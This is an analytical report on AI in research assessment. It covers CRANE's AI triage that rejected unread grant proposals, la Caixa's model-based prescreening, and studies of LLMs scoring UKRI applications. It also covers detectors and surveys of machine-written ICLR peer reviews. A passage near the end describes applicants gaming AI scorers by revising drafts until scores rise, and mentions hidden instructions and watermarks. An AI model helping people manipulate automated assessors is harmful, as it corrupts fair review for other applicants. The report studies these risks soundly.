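The ERC's 91 panels shortlist proposals at a first meeting, then interview applicants before a second ranking. In April, Leptin told researchers that each panel used to handle between 50 and 150 proposals, but that some now have more than 250 (*ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, 2026). The ERC has added panel members, simplified the procedure and dropped the requirement to discuss every proposal in depth.

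Panels give each proposal an A, B or C in the first step, and only those with an A go on to the second. Applicants with a B must skip the next annual call and those with a C the next two, while those rejected in the second step can reapply immediately. On 16 April 2026 the ERC announced that it would add a year to the bans for B and C. Someone who got a B every time could then apply every third year instead of every second, a third fewer applications. First-time applicants would not face a ban, but Leptin advised them to consider waiting until their proposals were more mature.

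More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest within days. They feared that the longer bans would shut out innovative researchers. Bart De Strooper of University College London said the rule discouraged people from proposing a very exciting project, because they could not apply again if it failed. The objection is serious because applicants who lose two years instead of one for a B have more reason to propose something safe. That would push proposals towards the centre of the field, as critics fear language models will. Ribeiro had received a B in 2025 and had funding only until the end of 2027. Under the new rule, he could not have applied again until the 2028 call.

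On 29 April, the ERC backed down and kept the old bans for the 2027 Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, which made Ribeiro eligible again (ERC, 2026). It tightened the rules only for Synergy Grants, where applicants with a recent B or C in any of the main schemes are now ineligible. The ERC has not yet decided the rules for 2028. If it keeps the present ones, the thousands who get a B or C in the current Starting Grant round will be barred from the next. Applications could then fall in 2028 even if researchers used AI more than ever.

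The grantees' association blames underfunding for the low success rates and wants the EU to double its spending on research and innovation. Doubling the Starting Grant budget would pay for about 746 awards, or 9.7% of the 7,710 applications, and panels would still have just as many proposals to read. The previous year's success rate was 8.8%, so one year's growth in applications would have offset nearly all the extra money.

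## Machine scoring of grant applications: the CRANE call, la Caixa and tests on UK proposals

In summer 2026 a British research network used an AI tool to triage grant applications, a task funders usually give to staff or experienced researchers. The tool rejected half of the applications. After protests, the network agreed to review all of them again.

### The CRANE call

Oxford University's computer science department leads CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment, which brings British academics together with government, industry and charities. Its £6 million in funding comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. On 15 June CRANE (2026) invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months, with about £580,000 to award in grants of up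 to £50,000. Each member could lead only one proposal, of at most 4,000 words, due by 31 July.

The call document warned applicants, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". CRANE added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. It did not name a tool, give an error rate or mention that the tool might reject proposals on its own.

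An applicant could reasonably have taken this to mean that a reviewer would see the tool's assessment and then write their own review. CRANE's panel ranked every proposal that reached it, but no person had read the rejected half, so no reviewer was accountable for those decisions.

CRANE had expected to announce results by 11 September. Two weeks later, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported the rejections and academics' dismay. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the whole review, including for applications that had passed. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page still listed the call as closed, with no results.

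Critics also blamed UKRI, which funds CRANE. UKRI forbids its own assessors to enter any part of an application into a generative AI tool. In its plans for grant assessment from October 2026, it commits to "the centrality of human judgment to funding decisions". An offline tool could have kept the proposals confidential, as CRANE had promised, but rejecting them without anyone reading them falls short of UKRI's commitment.

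A human check of the tool's rejections would have taken little time. At 250 words a minute, a person can read a 4,000-word proposal in 16 minutes, so one person could have read 50 rejected proposals (a hypothetical number) in about 13 hours. The second review will almost certainly take longer, and projects due to start between October and December may have to start late.

### The check at la Caixa

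The la Caixa Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses software to flag applications for rejection in its main biomedical programme, and a person checks each one flagged. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications in a typical year and funds about one in 20. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe how the system works in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. Most of them work for the foundation or for the companies that built the system.

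The software consists of three small language models pretrained on biomedical text. The foundation trained them further on the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores, from 1 to 8. Each model predicts whether a new proposal belongs in the bottom class (below 5.54), the middle or the top (above 6.19). The software flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review like the rest.

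| Round | Applications | Flagged | Restored by reviewers | Removed | Known winners among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper | 1 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | None of the 35 restored |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | Not reported |

The 2025 figures come from a report in *Nature*, quoted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The 2022 figures are the most informative because the foundation ran the software that year without acting on the results. Every flagged proposal still went through full peer review, so the foundation could see what it would have lost by rejecting them.

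Rejecting the 116 flagged applications would have lost one winner. At a success rate of 5% to 6%, 116 applications picked at random would have included about six winners, so the flags were better than chance at identifying proposals that would fail.

The human check, however, did not improve on the software. The reviewers restored 30 proposals, none of which reached an interview, and they agreed to reject the one flagged proposal that went on to win. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that the software had not flagged, and they would have rejected a winner there too. Both winning projects were very different from those that usually succeed in the programme. Peer reviewers had been divided about the flagged one because they thought its impact too local.

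### What 46 out of 122 means

In 2025 reviewers overruled 46 of the software's 122 flags (38%). That share is not the software's error rate, because reviewers need only a reasonable doubt to restore a proposal, which is a much lower bar than expecting it to win. None of the 65 proposals that reviewers restored in 2022 and 2023 won funding.

Some of the other 76 flags may also have been wrong, because the reviewers knew that the software had flagged these proposals and read them only superficially. At a workshop after the 2022 trial, some of them worried that knowing about a flag would put them off a proposal before they had read it, and suggested that the foundation might hide the flags. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that reviewers would then have to assess each proposal properly, which would take as much work as a full review. They stress instead that reviewers should restore a proposal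 when in doubt, because sending a poor proposal to review does little harm compared with rejecting a good one.

Nobody knows how many of the 76 proposals screened out in 2025 would have won, but the number can be estimated. Of the 638 proposals that went to peer review, 34 won, or 5.3%. If the screening worked no better than chance, the rejected proposals would have won at the same rate, giving about four winners. If they were like the 86 that the system would have removed in 2022, about one would have won. The foundation therefore probably loses about one winner a year.

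In return, peer reviewers had 11% fewer proposals to assess, but two people each had to look at 122 flagged ones. Many reviewers at the workshop doubted that this modest saving was worth the trouble. They suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation rejected this because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and a lottery might fund some of them.

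The foundation could keep measuring its errors by sending a random sample of the confirmed rejections to peer review each year. Because so few proposals win funding, it would have to compare review scores instead of counting awards, but reviewing even 20 proposals a year would soon show whether good ones were being rejected.

### Models against reviewers on 2,267 applications

The la Caixa models were trained on the programme's past decisions. Most funders would find it easier to give a general-purpose model the assessment criteria and ask for a score. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,267 applications to EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council. The applications, both successful and unsuccessful, came from four open calls in 2023.

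UKRI kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only open models that run offline. They tested six, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, performed best. It scored each proposal ten times, with differently worded instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then compared Gemma's ranking of the proposals with the human assessors' ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

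Gemma agreed with individual reviewers somewhat less than they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.24. Its correlation with the reviewers' average scores was 0.26, but this isn't comparable with the 0.24 between individual reviewers, because an average contains less random error than a single score and is easier to match.

Gemma's scores matched those of the funding panel members, who scored the shortlisted proposals before meeting, much less closely. Its correlation with individual panellists was 0.14, against 0.38 between panellists. However, panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement must come from reading the same reviews, which Gemma did not have.

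The correlations also allow a rough estimate of how well triage would work. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve and a funder rejects the half of its applications that Gemma ranks lowest. At a correlation of 0.26, it would reject about 36% of the applications that reviewers would have placed in their top fifth, compared with 50% if it chose at random. If it rejected only the lowest fifth, it would reject about 11% of that top group, compared with 20% at random.

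These losses are large for a process meant only to remove hopeless cases, and they are much larger when the funder cuts half of the applications, as CRANE did. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate than Gemma, but even at a correlation of 0.8, the highest that Thelwall and colleagues cite from earlier work, cutting half would lose about 5% of the top group. That correlation comes from a study of proposals to use a physics facility, which are a narrower kind of application.

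Gemma looks more useful as a replacement for one of several reviewers, which Thelwall and colleagues also suggest. Their figures imply that the average score from three reviewers would correlate at about 0.70 with the average from a very large number of reviewers. The correlation would be about 0.62 with two reviewers, and about 0.66 with two reviewers plus Gemma, all weighted equally. Gemma would recover roughly half of the correlation lost by dropping the third reviewer. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' shared opinion is the right answer.

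Gemma's scores were useful only for ranking proposals against each other, so a funder could not use them with a fixed pass mark. In one of the EPSRC calls, the reviewers' averages had a mean of 4.37 on a scale of 1 to 6 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so nearly every proposal got a fairly good score.

The models had only two sections of each application, the vision and the approach, and nothing on the team or the budget. They were also small, and already dated when the study appeared in September 2026. Both limits probably lowered the correlations. But a better model could improve only so much on this test, because the reviewers' averages are noisy. Even a model that perfectly predicted the consensus of all possible reviewers would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the average of three.

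More text does not always help, though. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.22 between the scores of several open models and those of the experts who judged Swedish medical fellowship applications in 1994. Gemma did better from titles and summaries alone (0.33) than from the full text (0.24). With only 142 applications, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the extra detail interfered with the model's scoring or the experts themselves relied heavily on summaries.

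### Flaws that the models missed

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model notices what is wrong with a proposal, which its correlation with human judgments doesn't show. The researchers made 42 kinds of change to six good, real computer science applications to EPSRC, each meant to weaken the application in one respect. An offline OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters then reviewed the altered versions, and three other models judged whether each review had criticized the flaw.

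The reviews caught 21% of the flaws. The table gives the rate for each type of flaw, calculated from the study's counts with half credit for partial answers.

| Type of flaw | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | The call asks for something the proposal does not offer | 41% |
| Funding | Costs inflated or left unjustified | 33% |
| Timeline | Tasks squeezed into too little time | 21% |
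| Impact | Relevant partners replaced with irrelevant ones | 15% |
| Team | Key people removed | 10% |
| Clarity | Methods made vague, background facts deleted | 6% |

The model was therefore best at the checks an administrator might do, and it missed most of the flaws that would make an expert doubt the project. Even the 41% may overstate its ability to spot a poor fit. The researchers created the poor fit by changing the call document, not the proposal, and they suspect that the model noticed because it had seen many such documents in training. The low rate for clarity, which included missing every unexplained acronym, is probably because models are good at guessing what an unclear passage means and so don't object to it.

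The model caught 29% of the flaws when it reviewed the proposal in sections, compared with 17% when it read everything at once. A "council" of five simulated reviewers, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, also caught 17%, despite needing much more computing. Scores from a single reading of the whole proposal were very unstable. Only 14% of their variation came from differences between the versions of the proposals, and the rest came from rerunning the model. A proposal near the cut-off could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next. Reviewing in sections raised the share to 50%, and averaging ten runs, as Thelwall and colleagues did, should also make scores more stable.

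Thorne and colleagues did not give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have caught many more of the flaws. An expert might not flag an unexplained acronym either. All six proposals came from one computer science department and the reviewing model was small, so the ranking of the flaws probably applies to other models better than the exact rates do.

### UKRI's trial and the Open University project

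UKRI wants to at least halve its grant processing time by 2031, which gives it a strong reason to consider automation. Salmon (2026) reports in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organization had "gulped" when he set the target. Alongside seven other changes to its procedures, UKRI is planning a trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

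Like la Caixa's trial of 2022, UKRI's test on past proposals puts no current applicant at risk. It can also show how often AI would have rejected a proposal that won, which a funder cannot measure once it acts on the AI's rejections. To interpret the results, UKRI will need a second panel of experts to assess some of the same applications. If AI agrees with 75% of past decisions, for example, a second panel might not have agreed with more. Even high agreement would not prove much about the quality of the AI's judgements, since a model can copy a panel's mistakes along with its good decisions.

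The study of 2,267 applications came from a 12-month project that UKRI funded with £106,078. According to The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, its researchers and others at the universities of Sheffield and Salford planned to test AI in four roles: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining human reviewers' opinions, and working as a set of specialist agents that each score one criterion. The team aimed to produce a blueprint for funders by October 2026.

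UKRI is already funding follow-up work. One project, worth about £100,000, will simulate how different uses of AI would change rankings and reviewers' workload, and turn the results into a toolkit for UKRI. Another, worth about £300,000, will study how people could manipulate AI assessments and how to prevent it. This second project starts in December 2026 with la Caixa among its partners, as The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience* reports.

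None of this commits UKRI to using AI in live decisions. Ben Steyn, co-head of the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, made that point in a paper on AI-based measures of research quality. He warned that giving a paper to a language model without detailed instructions "risks abdicating responsibility and accountability", according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026).

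### Should a machine reject applications?

The case for machine triage is that most applications fail, and if software can find some of the certain failures, reviewers can spend their time on proposals that have a chance. La Caixa adopted its system partly because reviewers complained about receiving immature proposals. A funder that wastes reviewers' time will find it harder to recruit good reviewers.

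The savings are proportionally largest for small grants, because a full review can cost more than it is worth. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might let AI alone decide on small grants. CRANE's call, with grants of £50,000 or less, was close to that case, but it caused enough protest that CRANE had to start again. Applicants may therefore not accept a rejection that no person has considered, even where the economic argument is strongest.

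They have good reasons. A rejected applicant can ask a funder for an explanation, and a person who made the decision can give one or admit a mistake. The la Caixa software compares a proposal statistically with earlier ones and has no criteria that could be explained, so the foundation can only show which sections raised or lowered the score. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this their main technical limitation, but they were even more concerned that applicants could not appeal. Thelwall and colleagues add that British funders leave most of the judgement to academics on panels, so a funder that used AI would take on more of the responsibility itself.

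The human check at la Caixa also has a legal purpose, because EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The check served that purpose even in 2022, when it did not improve accuracy. It would become a formality if reviewers nearly always agreed with the software, but they have overruled it in 26% to 38% of cases, which at least suggests that they read the proposals with some independence.

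Bias towards past winners is a harder problem, because a model trained on old scores is meant to prefer what scored well before. Trattner and LaRosa give the example of a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers. No dataset or partner organization exists yet, so a panel would probably find a similar project in English more feasible, and the language would stay unstudied. A model trained on that panel's scores would learn the same preference. La Caixa relies on its reviewers to rescue unusual proposals. They missed the unusual winner of 2022, though one case can't show how often this happens.

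Human panels have this bias too, but their tastes differ somewhat, so an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another. If several funders used the same model, they could all reject the same proposal. A lottery makes more mistakes than even a weak model, but they affect different people each time. This helps anyone with an unusual idea, and is the main reason to prefer a lottery when the model is only slightly better than chance.

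Applicants will also start to write for the scorer. Anyone can download Gemma, score a draft and revise it until the score goes up, without hiding instructions to the model in the text. The flaws that the model in Thorne and colleagues' study detected most often, a poor fit with the call and a badly justified budget, are among the easiest to fix this way. The model would mostly miss a vague method. According to Times Higher Education, Geraint Rees fears that if AI agents both write and review applications, the system will measure only how well they imitate what funders have rewarded before.

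Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider gaming a small problem for triage, since a bad proposal that gets past the software will still fail in peer review. This is true for la Caixa, where the software can let any number of proposals through. But if a funder always rejects the lowest-scoring half, each proposal that reaches the upper half through gaming displaces another. UKRI's retrospective trial cannot measure this effect, because the applicants did not know that a machine would score their proposals.

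Funders can avoid much of the harm by using AI to look for mistaken rejections instead of using it to reject proposals. A research funding programme at Stanford tried something close to this, running its normal selection and then showing AI reports to the decision makers before they settled the final shortlist. According to Stanford University's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, the reports included points that reviewers had missed and informed decisions on borderline proposals. This saves no work, so it would not help an overloaded funder. But it adds an opinion on proposals in the middle of the ranking, where Technopolis Group, a consultancy, thinks the decisive choices often lie. A mistaken report takes some time to read, but it can't lose anyone a grant unless the decision makers act on it.

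## How many peer reviews are machine-written? ICLR 2026

Funders and conferences can decide to use AI in their assessments, but individual reviewers can also leave the judging to a language model without telling anyone. In November 2025, many authors who had submitted papers to the machine-learning conference ICLR began to suspect that their reviewers had done this. ICLR makes its reviews public, so authors could compare the ones they received with thousands of others.

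A blog post from the time, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, collects some of the examples that circulated. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its introductory remarks. One team withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews that a detector labelled as entirely machine-written.

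The AI researcher Graham Neubig offered a reward for an analysis of the whole conference, and Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, carried it out. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully machine-written, and that more than half showed some use of AI. Emi rounds the total number of reviews to 70,000, but 15,899 is 21% of about 75,700. Authors seem to have relied on models less than reviewers did, since only 9% of the submitted papers were more than half machine text.

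The reviews with the most AI text also had the highest scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers let the model judge the papers, since using it only to improve the wording would not have changed the scores. But the scores are weak evidence of this, because hurried reviewers may be more likely both to use a model and to give a generous score, which needs less justification than a harsh one. The blog post also mentions earlier informal analyses in which machine-written reviews were harsher than human ones.

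### ICLR's rules and response

ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for whatever the model wrote. Reviewers could use them for help with spelling and grammar. According to Emi's summary, letting a model write the whole review could breach the conference's code of ethics, because the reviewer would be presenting an outside opinion as their own and breaking confidentiality.

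ICLR responded to the complaints on 19 November. It planned to use detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for its area chairs to check. Because detectors make mistakes, the area chairs would look for concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews of this kind could have their own submissions desk-rejected. ICLR also asked authors who received such reviews to send the evidence confidentially to the area chairs.

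Like NIH's penalties for invented references, this procedure relies on faults that anyone can check. But it misses the reviews Emi complains about most, which are long and polite and ask for a few more experiments without saying anything false. The penalty can also hurt co-authors of the reviewer's own paper who did nothing wrong.

### What "fully AI-generated" covers

Emi checked the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It labelled none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes unaided human writing for a machine's. The check doesn't measure how the detector labels human reviews polished with a language model, because the 2022 sample included none.

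Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from conferences held in 2017 or earlier. They then had language models produce more reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input, bringing the total to 50,156 reviews.

At one extreme, the model got only the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines, sometimes with general advice on good reviewing. In between, it got the paper and the main points of a human review and had to expand on them. These points averaged 163 words, and the resulting reviews averaged 679. At the other extreme, it got a finished human review without the paper and had to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the content.

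Pangram's detector labels each review "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table shows how often it applied the "AI" label in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions. The figure for careless polishing comes from a separate experiment.

| How the review came about | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it without AI | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it under strict instructions | 3.1% |
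| A person wrote it and a model polished it under careless instructions, adding content | About 20% |
| A model elaborated on a person's main points | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% |
| A model wrote it from the paper, guidelines and general advice | 99.3% |

Overall, Pangram caught 98.3% of the reviews that a model had written without human input. GPTZero, a rival product, caught 95.8% of them, but it also labelled 1% of the unaided human reviews and 3.4% of the polished ones as "AI". These results may overstate the accuracy of both products, which could have been trained on the old human reviews.

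Strict polishing cannot explain much of the 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram flagged. Suppose every review was either fully machine-written or written by a person and then strictly polished by a model. At the error rates in the table, 19% would have to be fully machine-written for Pangram to flag 21%.

Reviews that a model expanded from someone's notes could account for far more of the flagged reviews, because Pangram nearly always labels them "AI". At a hypothetical conference with 75,000 reviews, models wrote 10,000 outright, expanded notes into 5,000 and polished 25,000. Pangram would flag about 9,830 of the first group, 4,630 of the second and 775 of the third. That is 20% of all reviews, although only 13% are fully machine-written. Nobody knows the real mix at ICLR.

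Having a model elaborate on notes probably breaks a rule that allows only polishing, and Saha and colleagues count it as a violation. But a reviewer who reads a paper, finds problems and has a model write them up has still done most of what the conference wanted. The 21% figure combines such reviewers with those who uploaded a paper without reading it and so did none of that work.

### Accusing one reviewer

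NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations at that scale, and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. The second figure is an upper limit for Pangram, because its 3.1% error rate applies only to polished reviews. If reviewers had polished 25,000 of the 75,000, as at the imaginary conference, there would be 775 wrongful accusations.

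An error of that size hardly affects an estimate for the whole conference. The 775 polished reviews add one percentage point to the total, and an organizer who knows roughly how many reviewers polish their text can subtract that point. About 5% of the flagged reviews at the imaginary conference are merely polished, but the flags don't show which ones, so the organizer can't correct the verdict on a single review in the same way. An estimate can therefore justify changing a conference's rules even when the same detector gives too little evidence to punish anybody.

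Rules that allow only polishing are especially hard to enforce, because a detector has to determine whether the opinions in model-written text came from the reviewer or the model. The result also depends on which model the reviewer used. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Polishing can also change a review in ways the reviewer didn't intend. In one example, a reviewer wrote that some results "look good, but I'm not an expert in this area". The polished version opened with a recommendation to reject the paper and included requests for extra experiments the reviewer had never mentioned. The model had no instruction to preserve the content. Models also tended to add material when they had the paper or a generous word limit. Saha and colleagues advise reviewers to tell the model not to add anything, and to check the output.

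A complete ban would be easier to enforce fairly, at least with Pangram, which flagged none of the reviews people wrote unaided. Pangram would miss most minor breaches, since it labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human". The few false accusations would fall on reviewers who write in a second language. To imitate their situation, Saha and colleagues used ordinary translation software to translate English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, and Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results "AI".

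A narrower exception that permits tools that correct a text sentence by sentence, but not those that rewrite it, might work better. When the researchers accepted every correction that the writing assistant Grammarly suggested for 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". However, 100 reviews are too few to rule out that Pangram would label 1% or 2% of such reviews "AI".

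Some reviewers will also disguise machine-written text, which makes every detector less reliable. Saha and colleagues add that guilty reviewers can cite a detector's published error rates to claim innocence.

### Comparing what reviews claim

Newer detectors also look at what a review claims. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) based *Sem-Detect* on the idea that polishing changes a reviewer's sentences but not the criticisms. They had four language models write reviews of 800 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, and refine the human reviews of the same papers.

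Their program, Sem-Detect, splits a review into separate claims and keeps the judgements, suggestions and questions. It then compares each claim with those in three machine-written reviews of the same paper with the same score. Suppose all three include requests for a larger dataset and a clearer introduction. A review with the same requests looks machine-written, while one with a comment about a hidden assumption in a proof looks human. Sem-Detect combines these comparisons with statistics on the wording.

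For each review, Duarte and colleagues averaged how closely its claims matched the nearest claims in the machine-written reviews. The median similarity was about 0.73 for other machine-written reviews, even though they came from different models. For human reviews it was about 0.64, whether or not a model had refined them. They conclude that models tend to make similar points about a paper, while people bring up more points of their own.

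This overlap supports the concern that reviewers who rely on language models give something closer to one opinion than several, even if they use different models. Flaws that models tend to miss may also go unmentioned. However, the models in the experiment all used the same instruction template, which may explain part of the overlap. Reviewers who write their own instructions might get more varied results.

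Sem-Detect is a smaller advance in detection than it first appears. When it only had to separate human reviews from machine-written ones, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 76% of the machine-written reviews, while EditLens, the Pangram model that Emi had used, caught 61%. But the uncertainties on these figures are 11 and 16 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. When Sem-Detect also had to recognize refined reviews, it labelled just under 3.5% of them as machine-written, about the same as Pangram's error rate on polished reviews in the study by Saha and colleagues. It also mislabelled 0.66% of the reviews people had written without AI, which would be 495 out of 75,000.

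It also detected only 67% of machine-written reviews by models outside its training data, compared with 91% for the four models it was trained on. The rate was 65% when the instructions were new as well. Most of the reviews it missed were classified as refined, an error that understates a reviewer's reliance on AI and does not lead to a false accusation.

Duarte and colleagues ran both detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026.

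| Detector | Machine-written | Refined by a model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows who wrote these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. Sem-Detect's figure is probably too low. If it caught only 65% of the machine-written reviews and flagged no others, the true share would be about 8%. For the true share to be 21%, Sem-Detect would have to miss three out of four machine-written reviews, which is possible with models and instructions unlike those it was tested on. The detectors' estimates of how many reviewers used a model at all are much closer, at 56% from EditLens and 66% from Sem-Detect. The share of reviews written entirely by a model could reasonably be anywhere from under 10% to about 20%.

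In *PEERREVEAL*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) presented a successor that learns how to compare the claims instead of reducing them to a few averages. They tested it on 5,430 reviews of machine learning papers, *Nature Communications* papers, and psychology and social science papers in *PeerJ*. The test was deliberately difficult, because they had searched for ways of producing reviews that existing detectors would misclassify.

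PeerReveal recognized 91% of the machine-written reviews, 74% of those that a model had rewritten from human judgements and 82% of the human ones. Training it on reviews designed to fool detectors raised the main measure of accuracy, which gives the three categories equal weight, from 70.5% to 82.4%.

The most promising result is for the rewritten reviews, because the models produced them from notes on a human review and never saw the original text. PeerReveal labelled only 8.4% of them as machine-written, while Pangram chose "AI" more than nine times out of ten in a similar test. The models in that earlier test had to elaborate on the notes and could consult the paper, so the results aren't directly comparable, but looking at the claims does seem to help where the wording is no guide.

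PeerReveal still makes too many mistakes to support an accusation. It labelled 1.7% of unaided human reviews as machine-written, a rate that would wrongly flag almost 1,300 out of 75,000. At a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged only 1% of human and rewritten reviews but caught 61% of the machine-written ones, fewer than the 73% caught by a simpler program with the same special training. On the reviews that Saha and colleagues collected, it was only slightly more accurate than that kind of simpler program. Li and colleagues themselves say that nobody should use a detector as the sole evidence of misconduct. In 2026, ICML used a hidden-text watermark, a trace planted through text that human readers do not see. This method avoids guessing from style or content.

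### Growth since 2022

A detector with unknown errors can still show a trend if researchers apply the same version to every year's reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and reviews written by a DeepSeek model, then applied it to samples of later reviews from ICLR and *Nature Communications*.

| Year | ICLR reviews | Labelled machine-written | *Nature Communications* reviews | Labelled machine-written |
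|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,937 | 0.1% | 348 | 0% |
| 2023 | 1,887 | 0% | 287 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 1,818 | 7.3% | 460 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1,961 | 20.0% | 406 | 12.3% |

The rise is far too large to be chance, and the near-zero figures for the first two years show that the detector rarely flags ordinary human writing. The rise started later at the journal than at the conference, but the journal was catching up by 2025. The journal's steepest rise came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, some months after OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a better model. Shen and Wang suggest that the model's release partly explains the rise.

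Shen and Wang's estimate for ICLR 2025 is almost the same as Pangram's for ICLR 2026. This is probably because the detectors draw the line between polished and machine-written text in different places. It seems less likely that machine-written reviews stopped increasing for a year, since models were improving and use was spreading elsewhere. Shen and Wang trained their detector only on fully human and fully machine-written text, so it had to classify every mixed review as one or the other. Their table is therefore better evidence of growth than of how many reviews were fully machine-written in any one year.

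### What reviewers report

In a survey, researchers can ask reviewers directly about things that can only be inferred with a detector, such as whether they read the paper. The highest survey figure comes from the publisher Frontiers, which surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. Its *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, but does not give the wording of the question. Pangram's similar figure of "over half" is a share of reviews rather than of reviewers. Someone who used a chatbot for one review out of ten could count as a user in a survey.

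The Frontiers result also depends heavily on where the respondents work. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), 77% of respondents in China had used AI in peer review, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. A sample with more researchers from North America and fewer from China would have produced a lower total.

IOP Publishing's survey of physical scientists, *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), asked whether they had "ever used any AI tools" to support them with peer review, and 113 of 348 (32%) said yes. These were their uses, with more than one answer allowed.

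| Use of AI in reviewing | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 |
| Digesting or summarizing the article | 46 |
| Translating a review into English | 30 |
| Turning a simple review or a list of points into a longer review | 15 |
| Uploading part of an article and asking for a review | 6 |
| Uploading a full article and asking for a review | 6 |

Only six people, or 1.7% of respondents, admitted to uploading a full article and asking for a review. That figure counts anyone who had ever done so, so the share of reviews produced this way is presumably smaller. The gap between 1.7% and Pangram's 21% is partly because the fields differ and partly because the detector counts notes expanded by AI as machine-written. But people also tend to under-report conduct that many publishers forbid. IOP Publishing had invited 30,570 researchers and only about 1%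 replied, and those who had broken a rule had little reason to respond.

The 46 people who used AI to digest an article may pose a bigger confidentiality problem than the six. Even if they wrote every word of the review themselves, they probably gave a chatbot some or all of an unpublished paper, and no detector that examines the review would reveal that.

Researchers are less keen on reviewers using AI when the paper is their own. Of those who answered, 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a paper they had co-authored, and 42% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to augment a report. *Nature* found a similar division in a 2025 survey of more than 5,000 researchers about which uses are acceptable. Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* reports that most accepted AI for editing or translation but disagreed about using it to draft papers or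 reviews. That survey mainly measured attitudes, so it adds little to the estimates of use.

### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS has gone further than ICLR and rejected work largely on a detector's evidence, though the work was papers, not reviews. For its 2026 position-paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view, the chairs required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. They desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule, according to NeurIPS (2026).

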